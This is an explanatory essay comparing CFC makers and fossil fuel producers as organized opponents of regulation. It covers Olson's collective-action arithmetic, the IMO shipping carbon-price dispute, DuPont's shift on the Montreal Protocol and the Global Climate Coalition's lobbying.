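# Concentrated fossil fuel companies as organized opponents of climate policy, compared with the makers of CFCs

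## Background: two concentrated industries and two treaties

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They are nontoxic and were cheap to produce, and they sold well for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which harms people and ecosystems. In 1985 British scientists reported a "hole" in the layer over Antarctica, a loss faster and larger than researchers had expected.

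Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), it originally required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by 2000. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end production completely by 2000, and the industrialized countries agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries make the change.

Greenhouse gases trap heat in the lower atmosphere. Carbon dioxide, the most important one that people emit, comes mainly from burning coal, oil and natural gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, industrialized countries agreed to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. Developing countries took on no numerical limits. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and it came into force only in 2005. Carbon dioxide emissions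 from fossil fuels reached 37.4 billion metric tons in 2024 and passed 38 billion in 2025.

People who compare the two treaties often say CFCs were easy to regulate because the industry was concentrated. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so negotiators knew whom to talk to, and regulators had only a few factories to watch.

A few companies can also organize resistance easily. In the year of the Kyoto conference, Maxwell and Briscoe expected climate policy to go worse than ozone policy, partly because its costs would fall on a concentrated group while its benefits would be spread widely. The small number of companies is therefore used both to explain why ozone policy succeeded and to predict that climate policy would fail, but that number alone cannot account for both outcomes.

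### Why small groups organize more easily

The standard account of why small groups have an advantage in politics comes from the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. When an industry defeats an unwelcome rule, every company in it benefits, including those that spent nothing on the fight. Each company is therefore tempted to free-ride by letting the others pay. Whether it contributes anyway depends on how its own gain compares with the cost.

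Suppose that defeating a rule is worth $1 billion to an industry, and that a lobbying campaign sure to defeat it costs $10 million. A company that would get 25 percent of the benefit will pay for the whole campaign itself if it has to, because it gains $250 million and still comes out $240 million ahead. If the same industry were divided among 1,000 equal companies, each would gain only $1 million, and none would spend $10 million to get it. The campaign wouldn't happen, even though it would return 100 times its cost to the industry as a whole.

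A company will pay for the campaign alone when *s* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *s* is the company's share of the benefit, *V* is the value of the result to the whole industry and *C* is the cost of the campaign. In the example, the break-even share is 1 percent.

Why don't the 1,000 companies just split the bill? It would come to $10,000 each, for a gain of $1 million each. The trouble is that one company's $10,000 makes almost no difference to whether the campaign goes ahead. If the other 999 pay, the company can keep its money and collect the gain regardless. If they don't, its contribution buys nothing. In an industry of four or five companies that reasoning is much weaker, because each one knows that the effort may collapse without it and that the others will notice who stayed out. (They may still haggle for a long time over who pays how much.)

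Scattered companies do lobby, and Olson had an explanation for that too. A trade association can sell its members things that outsiders do not get, such as technical standards, market statistics or legal advice. Suppose an association charges each of the 1,000 companies $20,000 in dues for services that cost $10,000 to deliver and are worth $25,000 to the member. Every company has a reason to join for the services alone, and the association has $10 million left over, which is what the campaign costs. It can therefore lobby as a by-product of selling services. Environmental organizations do something similar when they offer members calendars, recreation guides and group discounts.

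Concentrated industries also use associations. In the 1970s the CFC makers and other chemical companies put about $3–5 million into a joint ozone research program through the Chemical Manufacturers Association. Fossil fuel companies later joined other businesses in the Global Climate Coalition (GCC), a US-based group that opposed mandatory emission limits from 1989 to 2002. Concentration makes such pooling easier and more reliable, but a scattered industry that already has an association can also do it.

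Olson's reasoning also applies to people who would benefit from cleaner air or a stable climate. Each has a tiny stake in any one rule and every reason to let others do the work, while the costs of regulation fall heavily on companies that are already organized. Taken strictly, this implies that environmental laws should hardly ever pass unless some organized business profits from them, yet they do pass. Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* calls Olson's model "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete" and offers two reasons. Many people give money to environmental groups because they believe in the cause, even when their personal stake is too small to justify it. Legislators also worry about voters who normally pay no attention, because a skilled campaigner or a scandal can suddenly make those voters angry.

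He also describes an older observation by the political scientist Marver Bernstein that regulatory laws tend to result from short bursts of public agitation, after which attention fades but the regulated companies remain. If that is right, organized industries have their greatest advantage during the long quiet periods. The Antarctic ozone hole set off one such burst, and climate change has set off several, with quiet years in between.

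### How concentrated the two industries are

Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. In the mid-1970s the largest, the American company DuPont, had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

The best figures for fossil fuels come from Carbon Majors, a database maintained by the think tank InfluenceMap. It calculates emissions from the output of the world's largest producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, 32 companies accounted for half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 2024, down from 36 a year earlier and 38 five years earlier. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* attributes 27.6 percent of the 2024 global total to the ten largest.

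Fossil fuel production is much less concentrated than CFC production was. The largest fossil fuel producer, Saudi Aramco, had a share of 4.51 percent in the 2023 edition of Carbon Majors, roughly a fifth of DuPont's share of world CFC capacity. A competition regulator would not normally worry about a market whose largest seller had a share below 5 percent.

A company can justify lobbying with a much smaller share of an industry than it would need to control the market. In the worked example, just over 1 percent of the benefit was enough to cover the cost of the whole campaign. If a company's share of emissions very roughly measures its stake in defeating a global limit, 19 of the 20 largest producers in the 2023 list had a large enough stake. ExxonMobil, at 1.33 percent, and Chevron, at 1.14 percent, were the only investor-owned companies among them. Shell, at 0.97 percent, fell just short.

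As the cost of a rule rises, companies with a smaller share of the industry also have reason to fund a campaign against it by themselves. If a rule would cost an industry $100 billion and the campaign still costs $10 million, even one of 1,000 equal companies would save $100 million and would pay for the campaign alone. Serious limits on fossil fuels plausibly involve sums of that size or larger, so the difference between half a dozen producers and a few dozen probably matters less than it first appears, and both industries were well able to organize.

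Nearly 90 percent of the emissions in the Carbon Majors database come from customers who use the fuel after the companies have sold it. These customers number in the billions and include drivers, households, airlines, steelworks and power stations. Gilliver (2026), reporting for Euronews, calls 32 companies "responsible for" half of the world's emissions, but this is accurate only in the sense that they extracted and sold the fuel or made the cement.

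An industry with few producers can still be hard to regulate. A government can easily collect a carbon tax from a small number of companies at the mine or the wellhead, but those companies pass much of the cost on to everyone who buys fuel. Buyers notice the increase, and producers can appeal to them as allies. CFCs had many users too, but the chemical made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator or an air conditioner, so users could absorb a large increase in its price. Fuel takes a larger and more visible part of most people's budgets.

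### State-owned producers and the shipping dispute

Fossil fuels also differ in who owns the production. The ten largest producers in 2024 were all fully or majority state-owned. State-owned companies accounted for 54.0 percent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions, and the 93 investor-owned companies in the database for 23.7 percent. The five largest producers (Saudi Aramco, Coal India, China's CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Russia's Gazprom) together accounted for 18 percent. ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, ConocoPhillips and BP, the companies most people associate with the oil lobby, together accounted for 5.5 percent.

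Olson wrote about companies that must persuade a government, but a state-owned producer belongs to one. That government already holds the whole national stake, so there is little free-riding to overcome within the country, and it has a seat and a vote in international talks. The overlap between company and government is sometimes visible in the list of participants. At COP28, the 2023 United Nations climate conference in Dubai, the Saudi delegation appeared to include Aramco employees, although Newsday could not establish their role, and Gazprom declared at least 16 employees as attendees. At COP30 in Brazil two years later, a group of countries blocked a proposed roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels. By InfluenceMap's count, countries that opposed the roadmap controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters of 2024.

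A dispute over shipping in 2025 and 2026 shows this kind of influence. Ships run almost entirely on oil and produce nearly 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gases. In 2023 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, set a goal of net-zero emissions by or around 2050. Its plan for reaching that goal, the Net-Zero Framework, combined a fuel standard with a price on emissions. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) describes two targets that each ship would face for the greenhouse gas intensity of its fuel. The easier target started at a 4 percent reduction in 2028 and rose to 30 percent by 2035, while the harder one rose from 17 to 43 percent. Owners who missed the easier target could buy credits at $380 a metric ton. Those who met it but missed the harder one would pay $100 a ton. Researchers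 at University College London expected the scheme to raise $11–12 billion a year at first, for cleaner fuels and for poorer countries.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia called for a vote on the draft and lost. Sixty-three countries voted in favor, including China, India, Brazil and the members of the European Union. Sixteen voted against, including Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and other fossil fuel producers. Another 25 abstained, some of them Pacific island states that wanted a stronger measure. The United States had walked out earlier in the week.

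Opponents of the framework then tried to delay it. In August, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, by four members of the US cabinet (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025), described the framework as a global carbon tax and warned other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate". When delegates met in October to adopt the text, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption and Saudi Arabia for a vote on adjourning for a year. IMO rules put the motion to adjourn first, and it passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, by S&P Global's count. According to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, not every country that voted to adjourn opposed the framework. The American threats make the vote an even less reliable measure of opinion.

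In January 2026, the Saudi energy minister and his Greek counterpart agreed to prepare a joint submission on the framework, according to PortNews. Greece has one of the world's largest merchant fleets, and its ministry described the two countries as coordinating with the United States. IMO members met again in London that December and, without voting on the framework, agreed on the outline of a weaker text. It would initially replace the two sets of targets with one, at a level still to be decided. It also adds a new way to comply, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Shipowners could invest in emission-cutting projects and earn a return on them, instead of paying into a common fund as originally planned. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that a company could in effect make money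 from missing its target. The earliest date for compliance is now January 2030. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that negotiators will work from the new text when they meet in April 2027.

Simon Kofe, a minister of the Pacific state of Tuvalu, blamed fossil fuel producers for the delay, complaining of being "held hostage to the profits and interests of petrostates and oil companies" (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026). The evidence mostly fits his view. Delay keeps up demand for fuel oil, and oil companies have taken a direct interest in the talks. Climate Home News' *Dozens of oil & industry lobbyists attended secretive shipping emissions talks* identified ten oil and gas lobbyists at one closed round of IMO negotiations.

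But governments also have other reasons for what they do. Several developing countries had argued that a flat charge on emissions would raise food prices and hurt their exports, and the American statement emphasized consumer costs and benefits to China. The United States also complicates the point about ownership, since private companies produce most of its oil and gas and its government still took their side. The cabinet members complained that the framework would shut out liquefied natural gas, a fuel in which they said American industry leads. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) describes the US proposal at the December talks as a voluntary reward scheme that would count that gas as an eligible fuel.

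Shipowners would have paid the charge, and they have a strong trade association, the International Chamber of Shipping, whose members operate more than 80 percent of commercial ships. Yet the association had supported a levy on emissions before the 2025 vote. It wanted a low levy, starting at $20 a metric ton, compared with $100 in the European Union's proposal and at least $150 in the Pacific islands' proposal. When the talks stalled in December 2026, the association said it was disappointed and asked again for a single set of global rules. Oil-exporting governments were also well organized, but they sought a different outcome.

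Olson's arithmetic also applies when an industry wants a rule. If obtaining the rule in the worked example, rather than defeating it, were worth $1,000 million to the industry, the company with a quarter of the benefit would still pay for the campaign alone, and the 1,000 small companies still would not. Concentration affects how well an industry can act together, but what the industry wants depends on what the rule would do to the things its companies own and sell. The CFC makers are the clearest example, because the same concentrated industry that fought limits on its product in the 1970s began to support a treaty in 1986.

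## How CFC producers came to support controls

### Resistance from 1974 to 1985

In 1972, before anyone had claimed that fluorocarbons were harmful, DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss where these chemicals, which include CFCs, ended up. Nineteen companies went on to form a research panel. The panel eventually paid for at least $20 million of work at universities and government laboratories, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

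After Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for research results before acting. It warned that businesses connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people. In a *New York Times* advertisement of June 30, 1975, DuPont promised to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. According to Greenpeace's critical history *Du Pont*, a trade magazine reported two weeks later that the company's chairman had called the theory "a load of rubbish".

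In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other CFC customers followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. By the time federal agencies banned nonessential aerosol uses in 1978, almost every American company had already switched. Pump sprays and other propellants were cheap, so companies could switch without much research.

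After losing the aerosol market, American producers had more factory capacity than they could use. Maxwell and Briscoe show that CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. Most European governments rejected a similar ban, so Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market.

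A second round of regulation seemed likely in 1980. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted an ozone loss of 16 percent, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to limit the remaining uses of CFCs and eventually ban them. DuPont helped organize producers and users into a new lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the plan. The Alliance had little to do because public interest had faded once CFCs were out of spray cans, and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, was hostile to new environmental rules.

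DuPont then gave up looking for substitutes. It had spent about $70 million on the search in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its chemists knew roughly which compounds to try. CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and replacing chlorine with hydrogen makes them less harmful to ozone. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in the refrigerant CFC-12 gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, and replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which has no chlorine. DuPont reported in 1979 that such chemicals were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten more years of research, according to Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of ozone policy and spoke to Grist (2011). Within about two years, DuPont and the other producers had stopped their programs.

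### The change of position in 1986

By the mid-1980s, refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales, and the industry expected growth of several percent a year. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, worked out how that growth would affect the atmosphere and found significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. The Antarctic ozone hole had meanwhile revived political interest, and EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, came to believe that strict American rules would come unless the industry acted first.

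In August 1986 the Alliance said it could accept mild international controls, roughly a freeze at current emissions. DuPont announced a new position the next month. It still saw "no immediate hazard" in current emissions and noted that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years. But because nobody could specify a safe rate of growth, it now thought it prudent to limit emissions worldwide, through a United Nations protocol rather than American rules alone. It said substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if the necessary incentives existed.

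Five years was half the time DuPont had given in 1979, although Parson says the company had done no more research in between. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the only plausible reason for the shorter wait seems to be a greater willingness to pay for the work. This suggests that the main obstacle had been commercial.

### How a limit on CFCs could raise revenue

CFCs were a commodity that many companies could make, and buyers chose suppliers mainly on price. DuPont had nearly a quarter of world capacity in the 1970s but earned little from it. The substitutes required complicated chemical engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which small producers could not afford. Each of the large companies planned to specialize in particular compounds, which would limit competition. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected the substitutes to sell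 at 5 to 10 times the price of the most common CFCs.

Suppose a company sells 100 units of CFCs at $1 each. After a ban, many customers find ways to do without such chemicals, and the company sells only 40 units of a substitute, but at $5 each. Its revenue rises from $100 to $200.

That revenue has to cover the substitute's higher production costs, new plants and the write-off of old ones. If each unit costs 4 to produce, the 40 units leave 40 for the new plants and write-offs. The result also depends on the price. At 40 units the company needs a price of 2.5 to match its old revenue, and estimates of the price varied widely. DuPont's 1979 figure of twice the CFC price would have meant a loss of revenue. In 1987 an expert panel convened by the EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram.

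No company could sell substitutes at the higher price while CFCs stayed legal. If DuPont had offered a substitute at five times the price in 1982, its customers would have bought CFCs from ICI or Allied instead. Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". A limit on CFCs removed the cheaper competition from all producers at once. Even a freeze would begin to do so, because manufacturers designing new refrigerators would not want to depend on a chemical that might run short.

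### European suspicion and the Montreal negotiations

ICI, Atochem and the German company Hoechst had the same long-term interest in selling expensive substitutes, but they resisted controls for longer because they still had aerosol sales to lose and their governments were not threatening strict national rules. They also had close links with those governments. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that company executives often sat on official delegations. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) also describes finding a European Community negotiating instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

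The European companies suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty to exploit it. By early 1987 they had reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one high enough to allow some growth. DuPont feared that the treaty might favor the Europeans, and its support depended partly on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not.

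DuPont did not lead the push for the 50 percent cut either. It had endorsed a limit on growth and wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted 10. When the American delegation pressed for the elimination of CFCs, the US producers objected loudly that they had never agreed to that. According to Parson, they felt punished for a good deed. DuPont supported the compromise that governments signed in September 1987, which was milder than the national rules it expected without an agreement. Atochem opposed the treaty until negotiations ended, then endorsed it along with the other leading producers.

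### From a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Heckert refused in a letter of March 4, writing that the scientific evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists led by NASA, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere, and by as much as 6 percent in winter. McFarland, the panel's only member from industry, joined Steed in recommending that DuPont end production. Senior managers agreed within a week, and on March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

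DuPont announced the phase-out before it had a finished replacement. Company officials said that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont was also ahead of its own government, since the head of the EPA did not call for a complete phase-out until that September.

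Hoechst, the largest German producer, followed in December 1988, after a German parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent cut. In April 1989 it set itself a deadline of 1995. CFCs made up only about 0.5 percent of its sales, and it was already moving from bulk chemicals toward more profitable specialties. Hoechst and Solvay, the other German producer, then urged their government to seek equal cuts across Europe. Germany then pushed for a faster timetable within the European Community, against the wishes of Britain and France, and the European position shifted.

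Thirteen producers had also begun to pool the toxicity testing of possible substitutes while competing to sell them. DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. After that investment, a slow phase-out was no longer obviously in its interest, because each year that CFCs stayed legal delayed the market for the new products. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable. That October, after a United Nations assessment found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, DuPont moved up its own deadline for CFCs to 1996, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. By March 1992 President George H. W. Bush had announced that US production would stop by the end of 1995, four years ahead of the treaty's deadline.

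### Four explanations and the dates

DuPont says that it followed the science. McFarland told Congress that the company acted in 1988 on the consensus in the panel's report and on its own evaluation of it (McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*). The dates support him for March 1988. DuPont reversed itself 20 days after Heckert's letter, and the panel's report is the only important thing known to have changed in between. But the findings did not make DuPont's decision inevitable. Falkner points out that most industries using CFCs read the same findings and kept defending the Montreal limits. DuPont's managers also knew that the report would lead to stricter rules.

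The explanation works less well for the early 1980s. The producers had stopped their research by about 1981, when the prospect of regulation had changed but the National Academy of Sciences' latest estimate of ozone loss was still 16 percent. DuPont could fairly say that the danger looked smaller after the Academy cut its estimate to 2–4 percent, but those reports came out in 1982 and 1983.

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas mainly credits people rather than findings. He describes an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who shared an understanding of the problem and pressed for controls. They supplied information to governments and manufacturers and gained influence inside decision-making bodies. Haas argues that by persuading the United States and DuPont, they changed the situation in which every other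 government and company had to decide.

This fits the order of events from 1986 on, when the Americans moved first and the Europeans followed. It also helps explain how the science reached DuPont's managers so quickly, because McFarland had studied atmospheric ozone for a US government agency before joining the company. But Molina, Rowland and several others in the network had been making their case since the 1970s, and from 1981 to 1985 they made almost no progress with DuPont. The company needed some other reason to listen, and the obvious candidates are the ozone hole and the EPA's renewed threat.

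Maxwell and Briscoe's explanation needs both profit and that threat. Low CFC profits alone cannot explain the timing, because the business had been disappointing since the late 1970s and DuPont had responded by cutting its research. When the threat returned in 1986, the company changed its position within months and revived the research program before there was a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had in effect chosen substitutes in 1986 and that the 1988 announcement only accelerated the plan. Heckert's letter complicates this argument, because a company eager for a ban would hardly have turned down three senators who were asking for one. DuPont may have wanted the new market on a slower schedule. Parson goes further and says that the industry's first move, in August 1986, responded to evidence of risk and had nothing to do with the availability of substitutes.

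Critics such as Greenpeace argue that DuPont denied the problem and delayed action until it could dominate the market for replacements. The delay is well documented, from the founding of the Alliance to the letter of March 1988. Greenpeace also quotes Joseph Glas, the head of DuPont's CFC division, on the "tremendous market potential" in seeing most of a $3 billion business regulated out of existence. But DuPont did no work on substitutes for about five years, when a company waiting for a profitable one would have kept working on it. DuPont then committed itself to a phase-out while its main replacements were still years from the market. This timing fits a company that delayed while it thought it could avoid regulation, and looked for a way to profit once it thought it could not.

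### The dispute over patents

The original patents on CFCs had run out decades before 1986, since CFCs went on sale around 1930 and American patents then lasted 17 years. Some writers have nonetheless suggested that DuPont wanted CFCs banned because its patents on them were expiring. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiration played no part in the decision. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the United Nations Environment Programme during the negotiations, said in 1990 that the industry supported the treaty because CFCs no longer had patent protection and the new compounds would be more profitable. The lack of protection does help to explain why CFCs earned so little, but it cannot explain why DuPont changed its mind in 1986.

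The second claim, about patents on the substitutes, is a version of the Europeans' old suspicion that DuPont had a finished product in reserve. Parson traces the story in print to a 1993 article that drew on interviews with ICI executives and, in his view, repeated their account uncritically. His description fits an article that Maxwell himself wrote with Sanford Weiner. By 1997 Maxwell and Briscoe were describing DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited and the breakthrough as something the Europeans feared.

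The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether companies had been hiding finished inventions by counting US patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. If they had, the signing of the treaty should have set off a burst of applications, because the inventions were suddenly worth protecting and a rival might file first. The counts were low and flat before 1987 and then climbed gradually. Compared with patents on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, they rose by about 400 percent, or by about 135 percent under a more conservative method.

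Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* takes the opposite view. It points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976, patented a way of making it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives shortly before and after the treaty. Both sets of facts can be true. Chemists had known the most promising molecules for decades but lacked affordable ways to make them in bulk, proof that they were safe to breathe, and equipment that could run on them. Nearly all the work on these problems came after governments had agreed to the cuts.

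### What went against DuPont

The treaty did not give DuPont the market it had planned for. Congress took part of the gain first. When a government limits the supply of CFCs, their price rises while the cost of making them stays the same, and the companies still allowed to produce collect the difference. To capture some of this windfall, Congress put a tax on CFCs that increased over time. (Maxwell and Briscoe date it to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, but EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* lists it under 1989.)

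The substitutes then came under attack, because HCFCs still contain some chlorine. DuPont had planned to use them to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs, and it told Congress that the mere possibility of limits would discourage investment and keep customers on CFCs for longer. The 1990 amendments limited HCFCs anyway and included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. ICI had put more of its effort into HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and European governments were soon asking for an earlier end to some HCFCs than the United States wanted. However, HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

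Customers did the most damage to the CFC business by finding ways to stop using CFCs. Electronics manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Chemical companies had warned that it would be the hardest CFC to replace. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small supplier, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner derived from natural products could replace it. Other manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or changed their process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 metric tons in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, while the chemical industry was still searching for a replacement.

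Falkner argues from episodes like this one that companies influenced the treaty mainly through what he calls technological power. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programs, so negotiators relied on industry to tell them which cuts were feasible and how soon. When DuPont endorsed a phase-out in 1988, it changed what governments thought they could ask for. But this power belonged to whoever controlled the alternative, often the companies that bought CFCs. European makers of spray cans chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs and harmless to ozone, and the chemical producers lost their influence over that industry. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners had closer ties to the chemical companies and mostly waited for them to supply a new refrigerant.

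Falkner offers this to correct the view that regulation forces companies to innovate. Parson and Dugoua give good reasons to keep that view for the years around 1987, when the prospect of cuts led producers to restart research they had abandoned. Falkner's argument is more convincing for the period after the treaty was signed, when it applied to every industry that used CFCs and some stopped using them much faster than others.

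The producers kept most of the market for large commercial refrigeration, but the overall market for chemical replacements shrank more than DuPont had expected. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15 percent of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances had moved to fluorinated chemicals. As a rough guide, a company that sold 15 units in place of 100 would have to charge nearly seven times as much per unit to match its old revenue.

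## How the Global Climate Coalition fought emission limits

Less than two years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, other American industries began to organize against a similar treaty on carbon dioxide. In the summer of 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen had told Congress that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. In June 1989, the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), an industry-wide lobby, set up the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) with 16 member organizations. According to *Advocating inaction*, by the sociologist Robert Brulle (2022), one reason was to avoid a repeat of the mandatory cuts that chemical companies had faced under the Montreal Protocol.

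DuPont's support for the ozone treaty did not extend to environmental treaties in general. In July 1989, 16 months after the company announced its CFC phase-out, a DuPont witness represented the GCC in the group's first testimony before Congress. The witness argued that the evidence of harm from climate change was inconclusive and possibly exaggerated, and that the United States should not act alone.

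### Members and money

Brulle reconstructed the GCC's history from 842 press mentions, 18 statements to Congress, tax filings, NAM's archives, four interview transcripts and the files of the Climate Investigations Center, a campaign group. He found no financial records for the years before 1994, when NAM was supporting the GCC, and could learn little about how its committees worked.

Membership rose to 43 within about a month and peaked at 79 in June 1991. On average, electricity companies and the coal, steel and railroad sector together made up about 45 percent of the members. Oil and gas made up about 15 percent, and chemicals and transportation about 12 percent each. Railroads carried coal, steelmakers used it, and carmakers sold gasoline-powered cars. The GCC was therefore a broad coalition of companies that produced, moved or burned fossil fuels, rather than an oil cartel.

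Oil companies probably had more influence than their 15 percent share implies. All the large ones also belonged indirectly, through their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API). According to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), the first chairman was a Phillips Petroleum executive, and a Mobil scientist co-chaired the science committee. William O'Keefe of the API took over the operating committee in 1994 and later ran the organization. The center calculates that coal, oil, gas and electricity interests made up 57 percent of the membership. Brulle's figures roughly agree, at about 60 percent for the same industries plus steel and railroads. Brulle cautions that nobody knows how the members divided power.

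The GCC recorded $8.3 million in spending from 1994 to 2001, with a peak of just over $2 million in 1997. That total leaves out its first five years and presumably the salaries of the company employees who sat on its committees. Even so, membership was cheap, with dues in 1994 ranging from $2,500 to $10,000 per company.

One company's $10,000 was unlikely to decide the outcome of a treaty, but members also got the kind of services that Olson described. In its first years, the GCC was largely an information exchange. It also gave companies access to United Nations talks, which admitted nonprofit organizations but not individual businesses.

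For larger projects, the GCC asked a few big contributors for money. It listed seven donors for a $630,000 publicity program in 1994 and 1995: the GCC itself, five trade associations and one company. The associations represented carmakers, oil companies, railroads, electricity companies and mines. The company was Southern Company, a large electricity producer that relied on coal.

### Disputing the science

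The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses climate research for governments. The GCC followed the panel's work closely, sent people to its meetings and publicized scientists who disagreed with it. In 1994 the GCC still told the public there was "no evidence of a warming trend that can be traced to man-made emissions".

The GCC's technical advisers were more careful in private. In December 1995 Leonard Bernstein, the Mobil scientist who co-chaired the science committee, drafted a 17-page primer for its members. He wrote that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential impact of human emissions, was "well established and cannot be denied". He also reviewed the theories of scientists who rejected this view and found them unconvincing. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* notes that in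 the same month a GCC bulletin cited two of the scientists he had criticized, Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen.

The operating committee approved the primer early in 1996, but only after asking the advisers to drop the section that rebutted those theories. The public learned of this in 2009, when the journalist Andrew Revkin's *Industry Ignored Its Scientists on Climate* described minutes that had surfaced in a lawsuit over car emissions. O'Keefe told Revkin that the leadership had not known of a gap between the campaign and the advisers' views, and that no board member had ever asked to suppress anything.

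In the memorandum, Bernstein accepted that adding carbon dioxide to the air could warm the planet, but not that scientists had already detected such warming and traced it to people. The IPCC had only just reached that conclusion, and had worded it cautiously. Brulle's claim that the memorandum presented human-driven climate change as an established fact therefore goes too far.

Revkin's newspaper, the *New York Times*, also had to publish a correction. He had compared the primer with an early GCC handout and overlooked a later version, as SEJournal explains. The GCC distributed the later version in 1998 and had it in some form as early as 1995. This version acknowledged that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming and said that scientists disagreed about the rate and size of the effect, but it still left out the advisers' criticism of the dissenting theories. The GCC therefore acknowledged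 some of what its experts told it but kept promoting arguments that they had examined and rejected.

The attack on Ben Santer was more public. Santer, a climate scientist at a US government laboratory, was the lead author of the IPCC chapter that supported the panel's new finding of "a discernible human influence on global climate". Delegates accepted his chapter at a meeting in Madrid in November 1995, and he revised it in early December in response to comments. The following spring the GCC circulated a memo accusing the IPCC of "scientific cleansing", because the revision had removed some statements of doubt. The trade paper *Energy Daily* reported the charge on May 22, 1996. On June 12 the physicist Frederick Seitz wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never witnessed a more disturbing corruption of peer review. Seitz had not attended the meetings or contacted Santer.

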